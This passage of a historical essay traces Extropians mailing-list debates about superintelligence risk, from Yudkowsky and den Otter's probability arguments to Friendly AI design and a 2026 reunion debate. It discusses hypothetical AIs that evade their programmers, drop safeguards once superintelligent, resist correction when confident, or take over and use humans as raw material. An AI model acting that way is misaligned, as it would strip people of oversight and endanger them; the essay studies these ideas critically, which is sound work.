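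Two members thought nobody should take the estimates seriously. Sandberg complained that discussions of Powers lacked "calibration", Burkhead's word for checking ideas against reality. He wrote that technology does not necessarily jump, and that if somebody has a piece of knowledge, others probably have it too or are close. Burkhead said the participants were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that there was "no mysterious protective field" to stop people being killed by their own mistakes. If a 1% chance of Earth's destruction was obvious, he asked, why not 10%, or 95%? His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks disaster is impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer 95% to 1%.

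### Den Otter's alternative

Den Otter would rather have had no Singularity than live "at the mercy of posthuman Gods". He objected to human Powers as much as to artificial ones, because he thought any Power other than oneself was completely unpredictable. A rational person, he wrote, would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could transcend himself.

Michael Lorrey pointed out that somebody has to go first, so if everyone followed this rule nobody would ever upload. He proposed screening the first candidates for integrity with lie detectors and something like an oath of office. Den Otter answered that dangerous people could beat the tests or bribe the testers, and that even the most benevolent person might turn into a genocidal Power. He wanted a group of people to pool their money and brainpower and upload at the same moment, so that nobody got a head start. A year later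 he added that the group would first test the procedure on rodents, dogs and monkeys, then have an ordinary computer run it, and perhaps shoot each upload into space in its own escape capsule.

Yudkowsky thought the plan would turn into a "snake-pit". If only one human could become a Power, everyone would have a reason to sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of winning would be at most one in a hundred. Uploading as a group would reduce this problem for the members, but outsiders would still have the same reason to stop them.

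Yudkowsky also said he would trust Elisson more than himself, because he knew how its motives worked and would not rely on any mind whose source code he couldn't see. But a seed AI rewrites itself, so its source code describes only the mind it starts with. That same afternoon, Lorrey asked about people who keep their word on principle. Yudkowsky replied that he had made it a rule for himself never to use humanity for spare atoms, since a fallible mind might wrongly conclude that it should. Once a mind became superintelligent, that justification would disappear, and so would the rule. His draft design had an AI keep its precautions for as long as it could and not plan any conditions for dropping them, but he also wrote that dropping them should become possible once it was a Power. Reading all of Elisson's code would therefore not show an inspector what it would do as a Power.

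Yudkowsky's best objection came in January 2000, when he argued that if becoming a Power might destroy someone's concern for other people, it might equally destroy their concern for themselves. In that case den Otter would gain little by becoming the Power himself. Den Otter had already said, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted in July 1999, that he could accept enormous personality changes as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control while they happened. That may be enough for him, but it gives everyone else no reason to prefer his upload to an AI.

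Other members wanted to enhance human intelligence without uploading, as Musick had urged in 1996. One of them, Paul, wrote in a message quoted by Yudkowsky that this preference seemed to put him in a minority and had alienated him from the movement more than anything else. Brown also recommended starting with neural interfaces, because he thought uploading was far harder than its supporters realized. Yudkowsky rejected enhancement, saying that it "just takes too damn long" and would have to begin in infancy to do much good.

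Uploading would take even longer. By Yudkowsky's dates, it would become possible in 2040 and reach ordinary people in 2060, so den Otter would have to prevent nanotechnology war for 45 years and AI for 40. Den Otter replied that only the first wave of uploads mattered, which cut the figures to 25 and 20 years. He thought preventing both for that long was "very hard, but feasible".

A first wave of equals might not stay equal. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had pointed out that uploads could copy themselves quickly and cheaply. He expected evolution to favour uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short. He also expected wages to fall as the number of uploads grew, although total wealth should rise. Even if den Otter's group all started at the same second, the member most willing to make copies could come to dominate the rest.

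### The two plans as products of probabilities

In July 1999 Yudkowsky compared the plans numerically. He gave den Otter an "extremely optimistic" 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload, and gave AIs an "extremely pessimistic" 10% chance of being benevolent. He concluded that it was "10 times better to concentrate on AI". But the two figures do not measure the same thing, because the 10% applies only if somebody builds an AI before the war.

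A fairer comparison multiplies the chances of everything that has to go right. Let $a$ be the chance that a hurried project produces a superhuman AI before a war, and $q$ the chance that the AI is kind. For the plan of waiting until people can upload, let $s$ be the chance that civilization survives the wait, $h$ the chance that nobody builds an AI in the meantime, and $u$ the chance that the first uploads treat everyone else well. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went right. Then

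$$P_{\text{hurry}} = a\,q \qquad\qquad P_{\text{wait}} = s\,h\,u$$

Yudkowsky's own estimates imply a rough upper limit on $a$, the chance of building the AI in time. If humanity had at most a 30% chance, and the coinflip accounted for ten-elevenths of that, then $aq$ was at most about 27%. Since $q$ was 50%, he must have put $a$ at no more than about 55%.

The following numbers are invented, and $a$ is 0.6 throughout. The last column gives the value of $q$ above which hurrying is the better plan.

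| | $s$ | $h$ | $u$ | Chance of success by waiting | Hurrying is better if $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War likely, AI hard to hold back | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| War unlikely, AI easier to hold back | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 37.5% |

If $q$ is 50%, hurrying succeeds 30% of the time and is better than waiting in both rows. If $q$ is 10%, hurrying succeeds only 6% of the time, which is better than waiting in the first row but much worse in the second. Yudkowsky said in August that his estimate of $q$ was 10% on some days and 70% on others, but that even at 10% AI was "humanity's best chance for survival". That is true only if waiting is about as dangerous as the first row assumes. It also explains why Yudkowsky replied "That's good enough for me!" in January 2000, when den Otter wrote that without hard data people must assume a 50% chance of extinction.

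Den Otter had tried to make the gamble look absurd by asking whether anyone would get into a machine that kills you 90% of the time and gives you total bliss the other 10%. No sensible person would if staying outside were safe, but Yudkowsky thought staying outside meant dying in the war. He answered that den Otter was offering him a 1% chance instead.

So den Otter's case depended on waiting being safer than Yudkowsky thought, and on 1 August den Otter tried to show that it was. He wrote that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years since the technology appeared, and that terrorists had not used nuclear or biological weapons. (He was wrong about biological weapons, since a cult in Oregon had poisoned salad bars with salmonella in 1984.) He thought most people would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war. He also thought defensive nanomachines might hold off the goo, and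 people might be living in space by then, but a malevolent AI would kill everybody.

The record of peace is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the risk of nuclear war were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years would still be about 36%, and the chance of a war in the next 25 years would be about 40%. Den Otter's point about survivors is better, because people who survive a disaster still have a future. Yudkowsky saw little difference between vaporizing the Earth and "just toasting it to charcoal", but his comparison assumes the worst kind of nanotechnology disaster.

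Den Otter's other precaution was a colony on Mars, where a few people could wait out the war until they could upload. Brown objected that an industrial civilization needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people to keep making technical progress. Den Otter thought a small base could manage for a couple of decades with automated greenhouses and equipment sent ahead, and could copy new technology from Earth if Earth survived. By March 2000, he admitted that going to space would not help much against AI (quoted in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky, 2000).

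Neither the war that Yudkowsky expected before 2015 nor the nanotechnology it required came about. He was right that AI would advance faster than uploading. But his argument for urgency depended on the weapons, and den Otter's scepticism about them has held up much better.

### Whether waiting could make AI kinder

The products above treat $q$ as fixed. If people can use extra time to learn how to make a kind AI, hurrying has a drawback that Yudkowsky left out.

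Suppose the builders wait $t$ years, each year carries a risk $\lambda$ of a catastrophe that ends the project, and research raises the chance of a kind AI to $q(t)$. The chance of a good outcome is then

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,q(t)$$

Waiting improves this as long as a year of research raises $q$ by a larger percentage than the percentage risk of that year, or $q'(t)/q(t) > \lambda$.

In another invented example, waiting carries a risk of 2% a year, and research adds one percentage point to $q$ each year. If $q$ starts at 50%, the first year's gain only offsets the risk of waiting, so the builders may as well go ahead at once. If $q$ starts at 10%, the first year raises it by a tenth of its value, and the builders should wait forty years, until $q$ reaches 50%. The chance of a good outcome then rises from 10% to about 22%. If the risk is 5% a year instead, they should wait only ten years,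 and the chance rises to only about 12%.

On this model, someone who thinks a kind AI is unlikely has more reason to wait than someone who gives it even odds. Yudkowsky treated the days when he put $q$ at 10% and the days when he put it at 50% alike, because he did not believe that effort could change it. In July he called the probability of friendliness "absolute", for enhanced humans as well as for AIs. In October he wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing interfered with creating them, not because people had "mounted a heroic effort". If so, $q'(t)$ is zero and every year of waiting is wasted.

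He also had an argument that holds even if research does help. Trying to control the future by slowing people down, he told den Otter, was like steering a car by shooting out its tyres. Stopping Yudkowsky from pursuing a Singularity would also stop his work on the motivations of AIs. The objection works against den Otter, who had joked that stopping Yudkowsky "wouldn't be all that hard". It is weaker against a delay that holds back only the building of powerful AIs and lets research on their motives continue.

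In March 2000 Yudkowsky considered how an AI's design might matter after all. If minds do not all arrive at the same ultimate goal, people might be able to build a guardian AI, which he called a *Sysop*, and instruct it to let everyone upload and to stop them from harming each other. He still wanted it before 2015. Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, since a simple glitch could turn it into almost anything. He called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" and would accept it only when there was nothing left to lose, for example if goo was already eating the planet or the last survivors were in a space station with failing life support.

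They also disagreed about what a delay was worth in itself. Den Otter thought that if death was the likely outcome, an extra decade of life was better than nothing. Yudkowsky calculated that humanity had already lived about five trillion person-years, so another decade for six billion people would add only about 1%. This compares the decade with the wrong total, because for a person with forty years left, ten years is a quarter of their remaining life.

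By then Yudkowsky was acting on his argument. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, resources and actions he thought necessary, and proposed an institution to carry out the work. He and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000.

### Whether anyone can foresee what a Power would do

Den Otter thought an unpredictable Power was too dangerous to create, while Yudkowsky thought that if nobody could predict its conduct, a coinflip was the honest estimate. But an estimate made from ignorance depends on how the possibilities are divided. The chance of a kind Power is a half if the options are kind and unkind, but a third if they are kind, indifferent and hostile. Li thought it more than 99% likely that people would matter less to a Power than virus particles matter to a human.

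Yudkowsky was so unsure because he could not think of any motive for the Powers that fitted what astronomers see. Some galaxies are very old, so he expected many civilizations to have already gone through a Singularity. If Powers were hungry, they should have eaten the Earth by now. If they rescued mortals to encourage more Singularities, they should have sent helpers. He concluded that everybody was missing some basic factor. Den Otter suggested that humans might be the first.

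The list had discussed this sort of ignorance in September 1998, in a debate about Vinge's idea of the Singularity. A common analogy was that posthumans would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond insects, so people could no more understand them than ants can understand cities. Finney (1998) questioned this analogy, arguing that insects don't understand anything in the human sense, so the fair test is whether their instincts predict humans about as well as they predict the rest of the world. Often they do. Butterflies avoid large animals, including some humans who would have caught them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution, without understanding their thoughts.

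In a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, Vinge himself claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He liked to speculate about the posthuman world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. A few days later, Mitchell Porter made fun of the debate by announcing that he had settled its main questions by tossing a coin. The answers he reported were that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible and would not uplift humans.

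Finney's argument undermines the idea that people can predict nothing, which is the main support for an even split. It is less reassuring about safety. Insects acquired their instincts over millions of years as those with bad instincts died, and people would have no such experience with superintelligences. A cockroach's instincts also don't warn it about a new insecticide. The most useful prediction for a butterfly, that anything so much bigger may be a threat, is close to den Otter's.

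### From Emlyn's two options to the 2026 reunion

On 29 September 2000, in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", a member named Emlyn saw only two options. People could impose a "Draconian crack down on everything technological across the entire world", or they could go along: "Put on your flippers and flying goggles, it's party time!" Emlyn thought the Singularity would emerge from scattered research and the world economy, without any committee deciding on it, but that people might still work out which starting conditions they preferred and steer towards them. Emlyn considered this one of the main reasons for having a transhumanist movement.

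Emlyn's first option had to cover all technology because the danger seemed to come from everywhere. Yudkowsky had argued in October 1999 that suppression would fail because AI and nanotechnology would keep getting easier to build, until one person could build either. A narrower ban is more practical if building a superhuman AI requires something large and visible, at least until people can build one without it.

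Yudkowsky now wants such a ban, but in July 1999, when den Otter called building AI "reckless to the point of being suicidal", he replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to stop or slow the Singularity. On 9 January 2026 he debated AI online with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by a self-described hardline supporter of AI, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count it as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

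His estimate of $q$ has fallen sharply. He argued that nobody can inspect how today's large language models work inside, and that a superintelligence built by the same opaque methods will inevitably lead to extinction. If $q$ is practically zero, then $aq$ is too, however quickly anyone builds the AI, and it can be worth accepting a considerable risk of ordinary war. Other participants replied that language models might only be tools for building the next kind of AI, which could be transparent.

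Max More stressed the risk of not using AI. Everyone now alive is dying of ageing, he said, and AI could help. Brown had made the same argument in 1999. Whether it justifies hurrying depends partly on whose survival counts. Roughly 1% of people die each year, so for somebody who cares only about people alive today, ageing adds about one percentage point to the yearly loss from waiting. In the invented example where $q$ starts at 10% and the yearly risk is 2%, the best delay falls from forty years to about 23, which still doesn't favour building at once. For somebody who also cares about future generations, extinction is worse than deaths from ageing, terrible as those are, because it leaves humanity no future.

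Several participants thought Yudkowsky was wrong to demand perfect safety. They preferred many imperfect safeguards, layered like slices of Swiss cheese so that each slice covers the holes in the one before it. If three layers each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail less than 1% of the time. The failures might not be independent against a superintelligence, because it could look for a route through all three layers.

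Some also suggested that if nobody can align a powerful AI, people might be safer augmenting their own brains. Yudkowsky was sceptical, as he had been in 1999, when he objected that augmentation would take too long. That objection should matter less to someone who now wants to stop the race.

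## The reply that good motives could be built in

If builders could reliably give an AI good motives, nobody would have to choose between taking a risk on a superintelligence and holding it back. Max More had hoped for something like this in August 1996, when he told builders to attend to a superintelligence's values. The next day Sandberg replied that values might be hard to code. He suggested an idea he liked from David Brin's short stories, such as "Lungfish", that people could raise an AI a bit like a human child so that it acquired human values as it grew.

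Sandberg also thought that an AI living on the internet might join the struggle against online censorship, because censorship would limit it too. The AI could have this interest in common with the campaigners without sharing their values or caring about them.

The comparison with children has a more basic problem. Kind parents tend to raise kind children partly because evolution has equipped children to want approval, copy adults and feel for others. A machine has none of these traits unless somebody builds them in. Sandberg had replaced coding values with coding whatever lets a child learn them. That might be easier, but he didn't say how to do it.

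Clemmensen had no method either. He was still wondering how transhumanists could further a humane morality in an SI, and ideally he wanted that morality to include "the uplifting of all humans". List members argued about methods at much greater length four years later.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

A member who signed as Zero Powers asked this question at the start of September 2000, and the resulting thread lasted all month. Zero Powers compared the AI to a person whose creators were ants. Such a person would probably thank nobody, resent the ants' requests as exploitation, and go off to explore the world. Zero Powers was not afraid of a malicious AI like the Blight in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but could not see why an AI would "give a hoot about our puny, little problems", in words that xgl quoted on 5 September. (The address xgl wrote from suggests that this was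 Xiaoguang Li, who had summarized Yudkowsky's case for hurrying in 1999.)

Brent Allsop compared humans to dogs rather than ants. He said that if dogs had created him, he would want to know what their sense of smell was like and would gladly help them see colour in return. He added that a growing mind could spend a smaller share of its effort on lesser creatures and still do more for them, since 0.1% of a billion is much more than 1% of ten. This is true, but the mind could also harm those creatures with the other 99.9% of its effort, just as people study ants more than ever but also pave over more of their nests.

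Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He told Zero Powers that an evolved human would resent being used because humans have inherited complex mechanisms for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation, but that a designed mind need not have any of them. He distinguished *supergoals*, which a mind wants for their own sake, from *subgoals*, which it wants because they help with something else. If all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, he wrote, the superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

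That last phrase is careless, because a mind that wanted nothing would have no reason to do what people asked, or anything else. Hal Finney had written, in a message that Yudkowsky answered the same day, that choosing requires some way of ranking the options, so a system that chooses its own goals would be "like proving your own axioms". Yudkowsky replied that in that case there was no problem. Finney's point supports Yudkowsky against Zero Powers, since an AI cannot pick better goals without relying on goals it already has. But it also means that a willingness to help people must be among the goals the AI starts with.

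Two days later Yudkowsky gave a better answer. Jon Reeves had asked why an AI would want to be *unfriendly*, when killing billions of people would take so much time and energy. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't want to be, and that the danger was a superintelligence that saw no particular difference between humans and other matter and used humans for spare parts. When Reeves suggested that an AI would value diversity, Yudkowsky asked how that value had got into an arbitrary piece of source code. Friendliness, he said, would be in the code because "the programming team put it there."

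Yudkowsky had now adopted Clemmensen's side-effect argument and Bostrom's remedy of December 1998, which he had then called exactly the wrong answer.

### Whether a superior mind would throw off its goals

Zero Powers did not think that programmed goals would last. In a passage xgl quoted, Zero Powers expected a sentient AI to ask who it was, whether it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders, and what was in its own interest. It might even read Ayn Rand, the novelist who called selfishness a virtue. Once the AI was sentient, Zero Powers asked, "aren't all bets off?" Xgl replied, as Yudkowsky had to den Otter, that self-interest is an evolved adaptation.

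On 28 September, J. R. Molloy quoted Samantha Atkins, who raised the same doubt from the machine's point of view. Atkins wrote that to an AI of human level or above, arguments for keeping it obedient would sound like a slaveholder's. Atkins also argued that nobody can program humans to be always friendly, and that people would have even less chance with truly smart robots. Molloy answered, "We won't know until we try."

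Both objections rest on confusing the ability to change a goal with a reason to change it, since an AI's present goals usually count against the change. Zero Powers wrote on 9 September that the AI would ask what was the best course for a being of its kind, and would hardly conclude that it should obey "ignoramus humans". But the AI would judge what was best by whatever standard its programmers gave it. Atkins's doubt has more force if the change is accidental, because a mind that rewrites itself thousands of times could lose a goal through error.

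Zero Powers found a weakness in Yudkowsky's position. On 6 September Yudkowsky had written that if there was no objective morality, the AI's existential questions had no answers, and it would have no better alternative to the goals it started with. If there was an objective morality, he wrote, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". Zero Powers pointed out that this was "pretty much conceding" that there would be little assurance of a friendly AI.

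Under this design, good motives protected people only if moral truth did not exist or happened to favour them. Yudkowsky had refused to say in 1998 and 1999 whether it did, and the built-in goal of helping humans was a temporary one for the AI to follow until it found out.

### Errors and loopholes

Michael Lorrey was less worried, because he expected people to supervise the AI. He thought a young superintelligence would learn how markets work and help humans in exchange for more processing power and independence, while oversight systems would put down any that turned out psychopathic. Yudkowsky asked where the desire for independence would come from. He also thought oversight could work only if the overseer was more intelligent than the AI, and that nobody could put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet". He wanted an AI whose desires did not conflict with its makers',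 rather than a way to control one whose desires did, and wrote that "one gets it right the first time".

Zero Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time. Yudkowsky said he had once written a large C++ module that compiled and ran without errors, but he agreed that zero errors was an improbable goal. He thought zero *nonrecoverable* errors should be possible, because the programmers could correct the AI while it was stupid, and once it was smart, it could recognize the errors itself.

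At an intermediate level of intelligence, an AI might be clever enough to evade its programmers but not wise enough to notice what is wrong with it. Even a highly intelligent AI could miss an error in its values. It can easily recognize an error in its arithmetic because it has a standard of correct arithmetic. But if the error is in its standard of what is good, it will judge the error by that same standard and find nothing wrong.

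Zero Powers also wondered whether anyone could teach friendship without teaching enmity, since humans evolved both together. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't counting on the AI to return anyone's friendship. He thought programmers should be friendly towards it because they would then tell it the truth and want it to understand, which he considered an engineering necessity for building a coherent mind.

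A member called Wilson remembered a science-fiction story in which people command robots to make humans happy. The robots notice how much humans complain about life and kill them all. Yudkowsky filed this under "Why the SI needs a grain of common sense". In another message, he advised programmers not to worry about loopholes, because a properly Friendly AI would not *want* to exploit them. That would be true once programmers had succeeded in building such an AI, but it doesn't help them tell whether they have succeeded, and listing loopholes is one way to find out.

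By 24 September Yudkowsky was frustrated that nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. Atkins told him that he needed other people to understand the project, if only to avoid being lynched or shut down. Yudkowsky replied that a rather small number of people would be enough, and that building a seed AI should cost less than a typical large corporation had spent on fixing the year-2000 computer bug.

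### Eugene Leitl and the fast Singularity

Molloy proposed breeding AIs to be friendly. People would raise millions of AIs about as intelligent as dogs, let some police the others, and breed the next generation from the friendliest. Molloy also expected compassion to grow with intelligence.

Eugene Leitl attacked this plan for most of the month. He thought a seed AI might take over the global networks and reach "god status" in five minutes. If it ran a million times faster than a person, it would experience almost three thousand years in each of our days. He expected the AIs to cause the extinction of all biological life "as a side effect of them going about their business". He argued that breeding millions of AIs would not help, because they would almost certainly not all start improving themselves in the same minute. Leitl wrote that only the first to start counted. It would wipe out the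 rest, then spread and split into many kinds. The friendliness of the average AI therefore hardly mattered, and he asked why the surviving one should stay friendly.

Leitl also expected "cyborg wannabees" to be left behind like everyone else. He called human augmentation slow, risky and technically demanding, and predicted that within 20 or 30 years people would have the computing power to breed an AI from scratch, while augmentation would have made "scarcely any headway". As he predicted, AI has advanced far faster than brain implants, although on ordinary silicon chips rather than the molecular circuitry he expected.

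Others hoped for a gentler transition. Natasha Vita-More described a slow, soft Singularity, in which people and machines cooperate closely and the machines never leave people behind. Emlyn thought a slow Singularity was a contradiction because exponential growth can't be slow, but something that doubles every twenty years is also growing exponentially. Atkins argued on practical grounds for planning on the slow version. It would at least be the first part of whatever happened, and people might be able to steer events during it, which could mean "life and death for billions".

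Leitl more bluntly rejected the hope that an AI would be grateful to its creators. He wrote on 26 September that the gap between AI and humans would probably be larger than the one between humans and viruses, and he asked Atkins whether she felt any sentimental attachment to cyanobacteria, which are our progenitors too.

Yudkowsky agreed with Leitl that one self-improving AI would leave the others behind, and complained that Leitl had not supported him when he was defending that idea alone against "the legions of Hansonians". But he asked why the winner should then split into competing kinds. He argued that splitting doesn't help an AI to be friendly, survive or bring about any particular state of the world, so an AI would split only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce at its own expense.

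Leitl argued from evolution. He assumed that copying is always imperfect and resources are always limited, so copies vary and compete whatever the original wanted. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a single designed mind, which could check its copies for errors and would have good reason to. Leitl's applies better to AIs that people have bred, because breeding favours whatever survives and multiplies, including behaviour nobody asked for. Leitl made the same distinction. He did not object to Yudkowsky's project as long as it avoided evolutionary algorithms, and he was "sleeping quite safely" because Yudkowsky had promised that it would.

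Leitl wanted regulation for everyone else. Research that evolved machine code would take place in secure buildings with no network connection. Data could go in but never come out, and staff would destroy old hard drives on site with thermite. He admitted that this would only contain infectious code and buy time. If somebody was about to build a superhuman AI too early, in defiance of a worldwide moratorium, Leitl "would nuke him without a second thought". Yudkowsky's treaty proposal of January 2026 includes a more orderly version of the same idea, a threat to bomb data centres.

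### *Creating Friendly AI*

Nine months after the thread, the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's design at nearly book length. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a Friendly AI as one that, once advanced enough to make plans in the real world, benefits humans and does not harm them, and continues to do so however far it advances. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods would fail in the long run. He also assumed, to be safe, that nobody could constrain the AI by force, so its friendliness had to come from its own motives.

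The argument about resentment develops what he had told Zero Powers. Yudkowsky considered what happens when somebody punches an AI on the nose. A human gets angry at once, because evolution has already done the work. The AI would have to reinvent retaliation one step at a time:

1. It notices that a fist has hit it.
2. It works out that damage interferes with its goals.
3. It predicts that the same person may do it again.
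4. It concludes that hitting back would make this less likely.

If the AI never takes the last step, it doesn't retaliate. If it does, retaliation is only a subgoal, and an AI whose supergoal is to help people will drop any subgoal that harms them. He treated selfishness and political rebellion the same way.

This is a good argument against the worry that robots will revolt out of wounded pride, but a much weaker one against Clemmensen's superintelligence, which has no pride. Safety therefore depends entirely on getting the supergoal right, and Yudkowsky tried to avoid having to get it exactly right.

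In an ordinary design, the AI pursues the goal its programmers write down, but in Yudkowsky's it treats the written goal as evidence about something outside itself, the goal they were trying to describe. He called this *external reference semantics*. When a programmer says "that isn't what we meant", the AI learns something about its real goal, as an astronomer learns from a new observation. A companion idea, *causal validity semantics*, has the AI consider how its goals came about. The programmers had an intention and typed it in. A typing mistake wasn't part of that intention, so the AI shouldn't treat it as binding.

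A calculation with invented numbers shows why such an AI might accept correction. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks is 80% likely to be what its makers wanted. The plan is worth 10 if so and −100 if not. The makers know which it is and will stop a bad plan if the AI lets them. Going ahead alone and letting them check are then worth, on average,

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

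So the AI wants its makers to check the plan. An AI with a fixed goal that the plan serves would be certain the plan was worth 10, and would see its makers only as possible obstacles.

The benefit of checking is the chance of being wrong times the loss, so it shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. At 99.9% confidence and a loss of 100, the benefit is only 0.1, and a small delay could outweigh it. A very confident but mistaken AI is then about as dangerous as one with a fixed goal. The approach also depends on the rule that tells the AI to treat its makers' words as evidence. If the programmers get that rule wrong, the AI may not count their later corrections as corrections.

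Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to outgrow its makers. He imagined a planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both groups ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would act rightly even if all its programmers were wrong about what was Friendly. If a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. This is attractive when the dispute is about a fact, as it is on the driving planet, but in a dispute about values the AI needs some way to tell whether a different philosophy is a better one.

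### When Yudkowsky stopped relying on moral truth

The change took several years. In March 2000 Yudkowsky still believed in moral truth, though he had begun to plan for the possibility that minds would not all agree. By 5 September 2000 he was calling arbitrary supergoals "the default scenario". Xgl noticed within days and corrected an earlier summary to say that Yudkowsky's design now allowed for the possibility that there was no objective ethics.

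The old hope remained as one of his two cases, and something like it survives in the 2001 design's wish for an AI with a better philosophy than its programmers'. In May 2004 Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, replaced the definition of Friendliness. The AI would now work out, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on the parts where their wishes agreed. The standard was people's own values, with no appeal to a truth that would bind every mind. (He joked that the paper would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days.)

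By that December he was calling his earlier trust in superintelligences a mistake. In essays from 2008 he described the change as a gradual retreat, and the dates in the archive fit that description. In 2000 he stopped expecting moral truth to settle the matter, and by 2004 he had stopped designing for it.

### Bostrom's paper on existential risks

On 12 May 2001, a month before the Friendly AI design came out, Bostrom told the list that he had a presentable version of *Existential Risks*, a paper on human extinction. In it, Bostrom (2001) warned that some of the gravest threats had "gone almost unrecognized". He had given an earlier version at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. When he posted the paper on the institute's site as *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments there too.

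The published version of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters roughly by probability and offered the order only as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a simulation that gets shut down. Engineered diseases ranked lower.

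Bostrom gave the example of an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, and kills the person who asked. He attributed this to programmers mistaking a subgoal for a supergoal. They had made the AI want the answer for its own sake, whereas people want it because it is useful to them. His 1996 list had included misprogramming without saying what the mistake might be. This example, which was very like Clemmensen's scenario, described one.

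Yudkowsky used almost the same example a month later, with the Riemann hypothesis as the problem. He thought it frightened people because they already knew that the AI's behaviour was unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand whatever people use to make that judgement, there might be no need to compromise on its design. But, as Bostrom had argued in 1998, an AI could understand such a judgement without wanting to follow it. Only a design that made the AI care what people meant, as external reference semantics was supposed to do, would solve that problem.

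It is unclear whether anyone on the list replied to Bostrom's announcement, but members already had the idea. In a thread from around the same time about keeping AI at bay, one member wanted to "hold the horses" until people were ready, and asked whether the builders also let their children play "soccer on a minefield". A defender of Friendly AI found this emotionally understandable, used Bostrom's phrase "existential" risks, and asked, "is that paper out yet, Nick?" The defender replied that nobody could eliminate such risks entirely. That is true, but the other member had asked only for a delay. Much later, an essay published by the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, called Bostrom's concept "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he focused on preventing the worst and neglected the opportunities.

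### After the 2001 design

Yudkowsky came to think that many people were repeating mistakes he had made. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed hard-wiring superintelligent machines to recognize expressions of human happiness and value them. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the solar system with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Wilson had made much the same point in his story about the robots. When Hibbard complained in June 2006, Yudkowsky explained, in a message copied to the Extropians' successor list, that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

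Yudkowsky also grew impatient with readers who thought he wanted programmers to write their own morality into an AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he insisted that the "good guys" do no such thing, and described setting an AI's values as an "extremely meta operation" that draws on the whole human species. In his 2001 plan, programmers were supposed to find errors by talking to the AI, which would be much harder with the deceptive AIs he described in his 2016 list on Econlib.

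Yudkowsky now regards his 2001 design as obsolete, and it can't be applied to present methods. It depended on programmers writing an AI's goal system and being able to read it. Today's laboratories first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it to favour answers that people, or other models applying written principles, rate highly, so no line of code contains the supergoal. This is closer to Sandberg's idea of bringing up an AI than to Yudkowsky's design. It also resembles Molloy's idea of breeding AIs, since the developers keep whatever scores well and may not know why it does. But the models don't compete to reproduce, so Leitl's evolutionary argument applies only in part.

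The argument about resentment has lasted better. In November 2025 a member forwarded Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* to the successor list. Drexler traces the expectation that intelligent systems will pursue their own goals to our experience of minds that evolved. Yudkowsky had told Zero Powers the same thing. Zero Powers had an answer that nobody took up in 2000. In a message of 9 September, Zero Powers argued that people's brains are much like monkeys' brains, yet monkeys don't seem to suffer over the pointlessness of life, so that torment must be in the software. If so, a mind could pick it up by learning. Human writing contains a great deal about resentment, ambition and the wish to be free, and a model trained on it may have learned to act on them without any evolution of its own.

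## Dynamic optimism and the charge of pessimism

Members who disagreed with a warning about AI usually gave reasons. But optimism was one of the movement's official principles, so they also had the easier option of just calling the warning gloomy. Whether the principle encouraged this depends partly on what Max More meant by it.

### What More meant by optimism

*Dynamický optimismus* (More, 1998), the Czech translation of an essay More had written some years earlier, defines dynamic optimism as a positive, empowering and rational attitude to what individuals and groups can achieve. More thought of optimism as a habit of thinking and acting as well as an estimate of the odds. He distrusted the claim to be a realist rather than an optimist or a pessimist, because optimists and pessimists also believe they are realists.

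He listed eight components of dynamic optimism. In his account, all optimists look mostly at the good side of life, seldom complain, question supposed limits and get energy from expecting to succeed. Dynamic optimists also keep improving themselves, experiment, trust their own abilities and take personal responsibility for the results.

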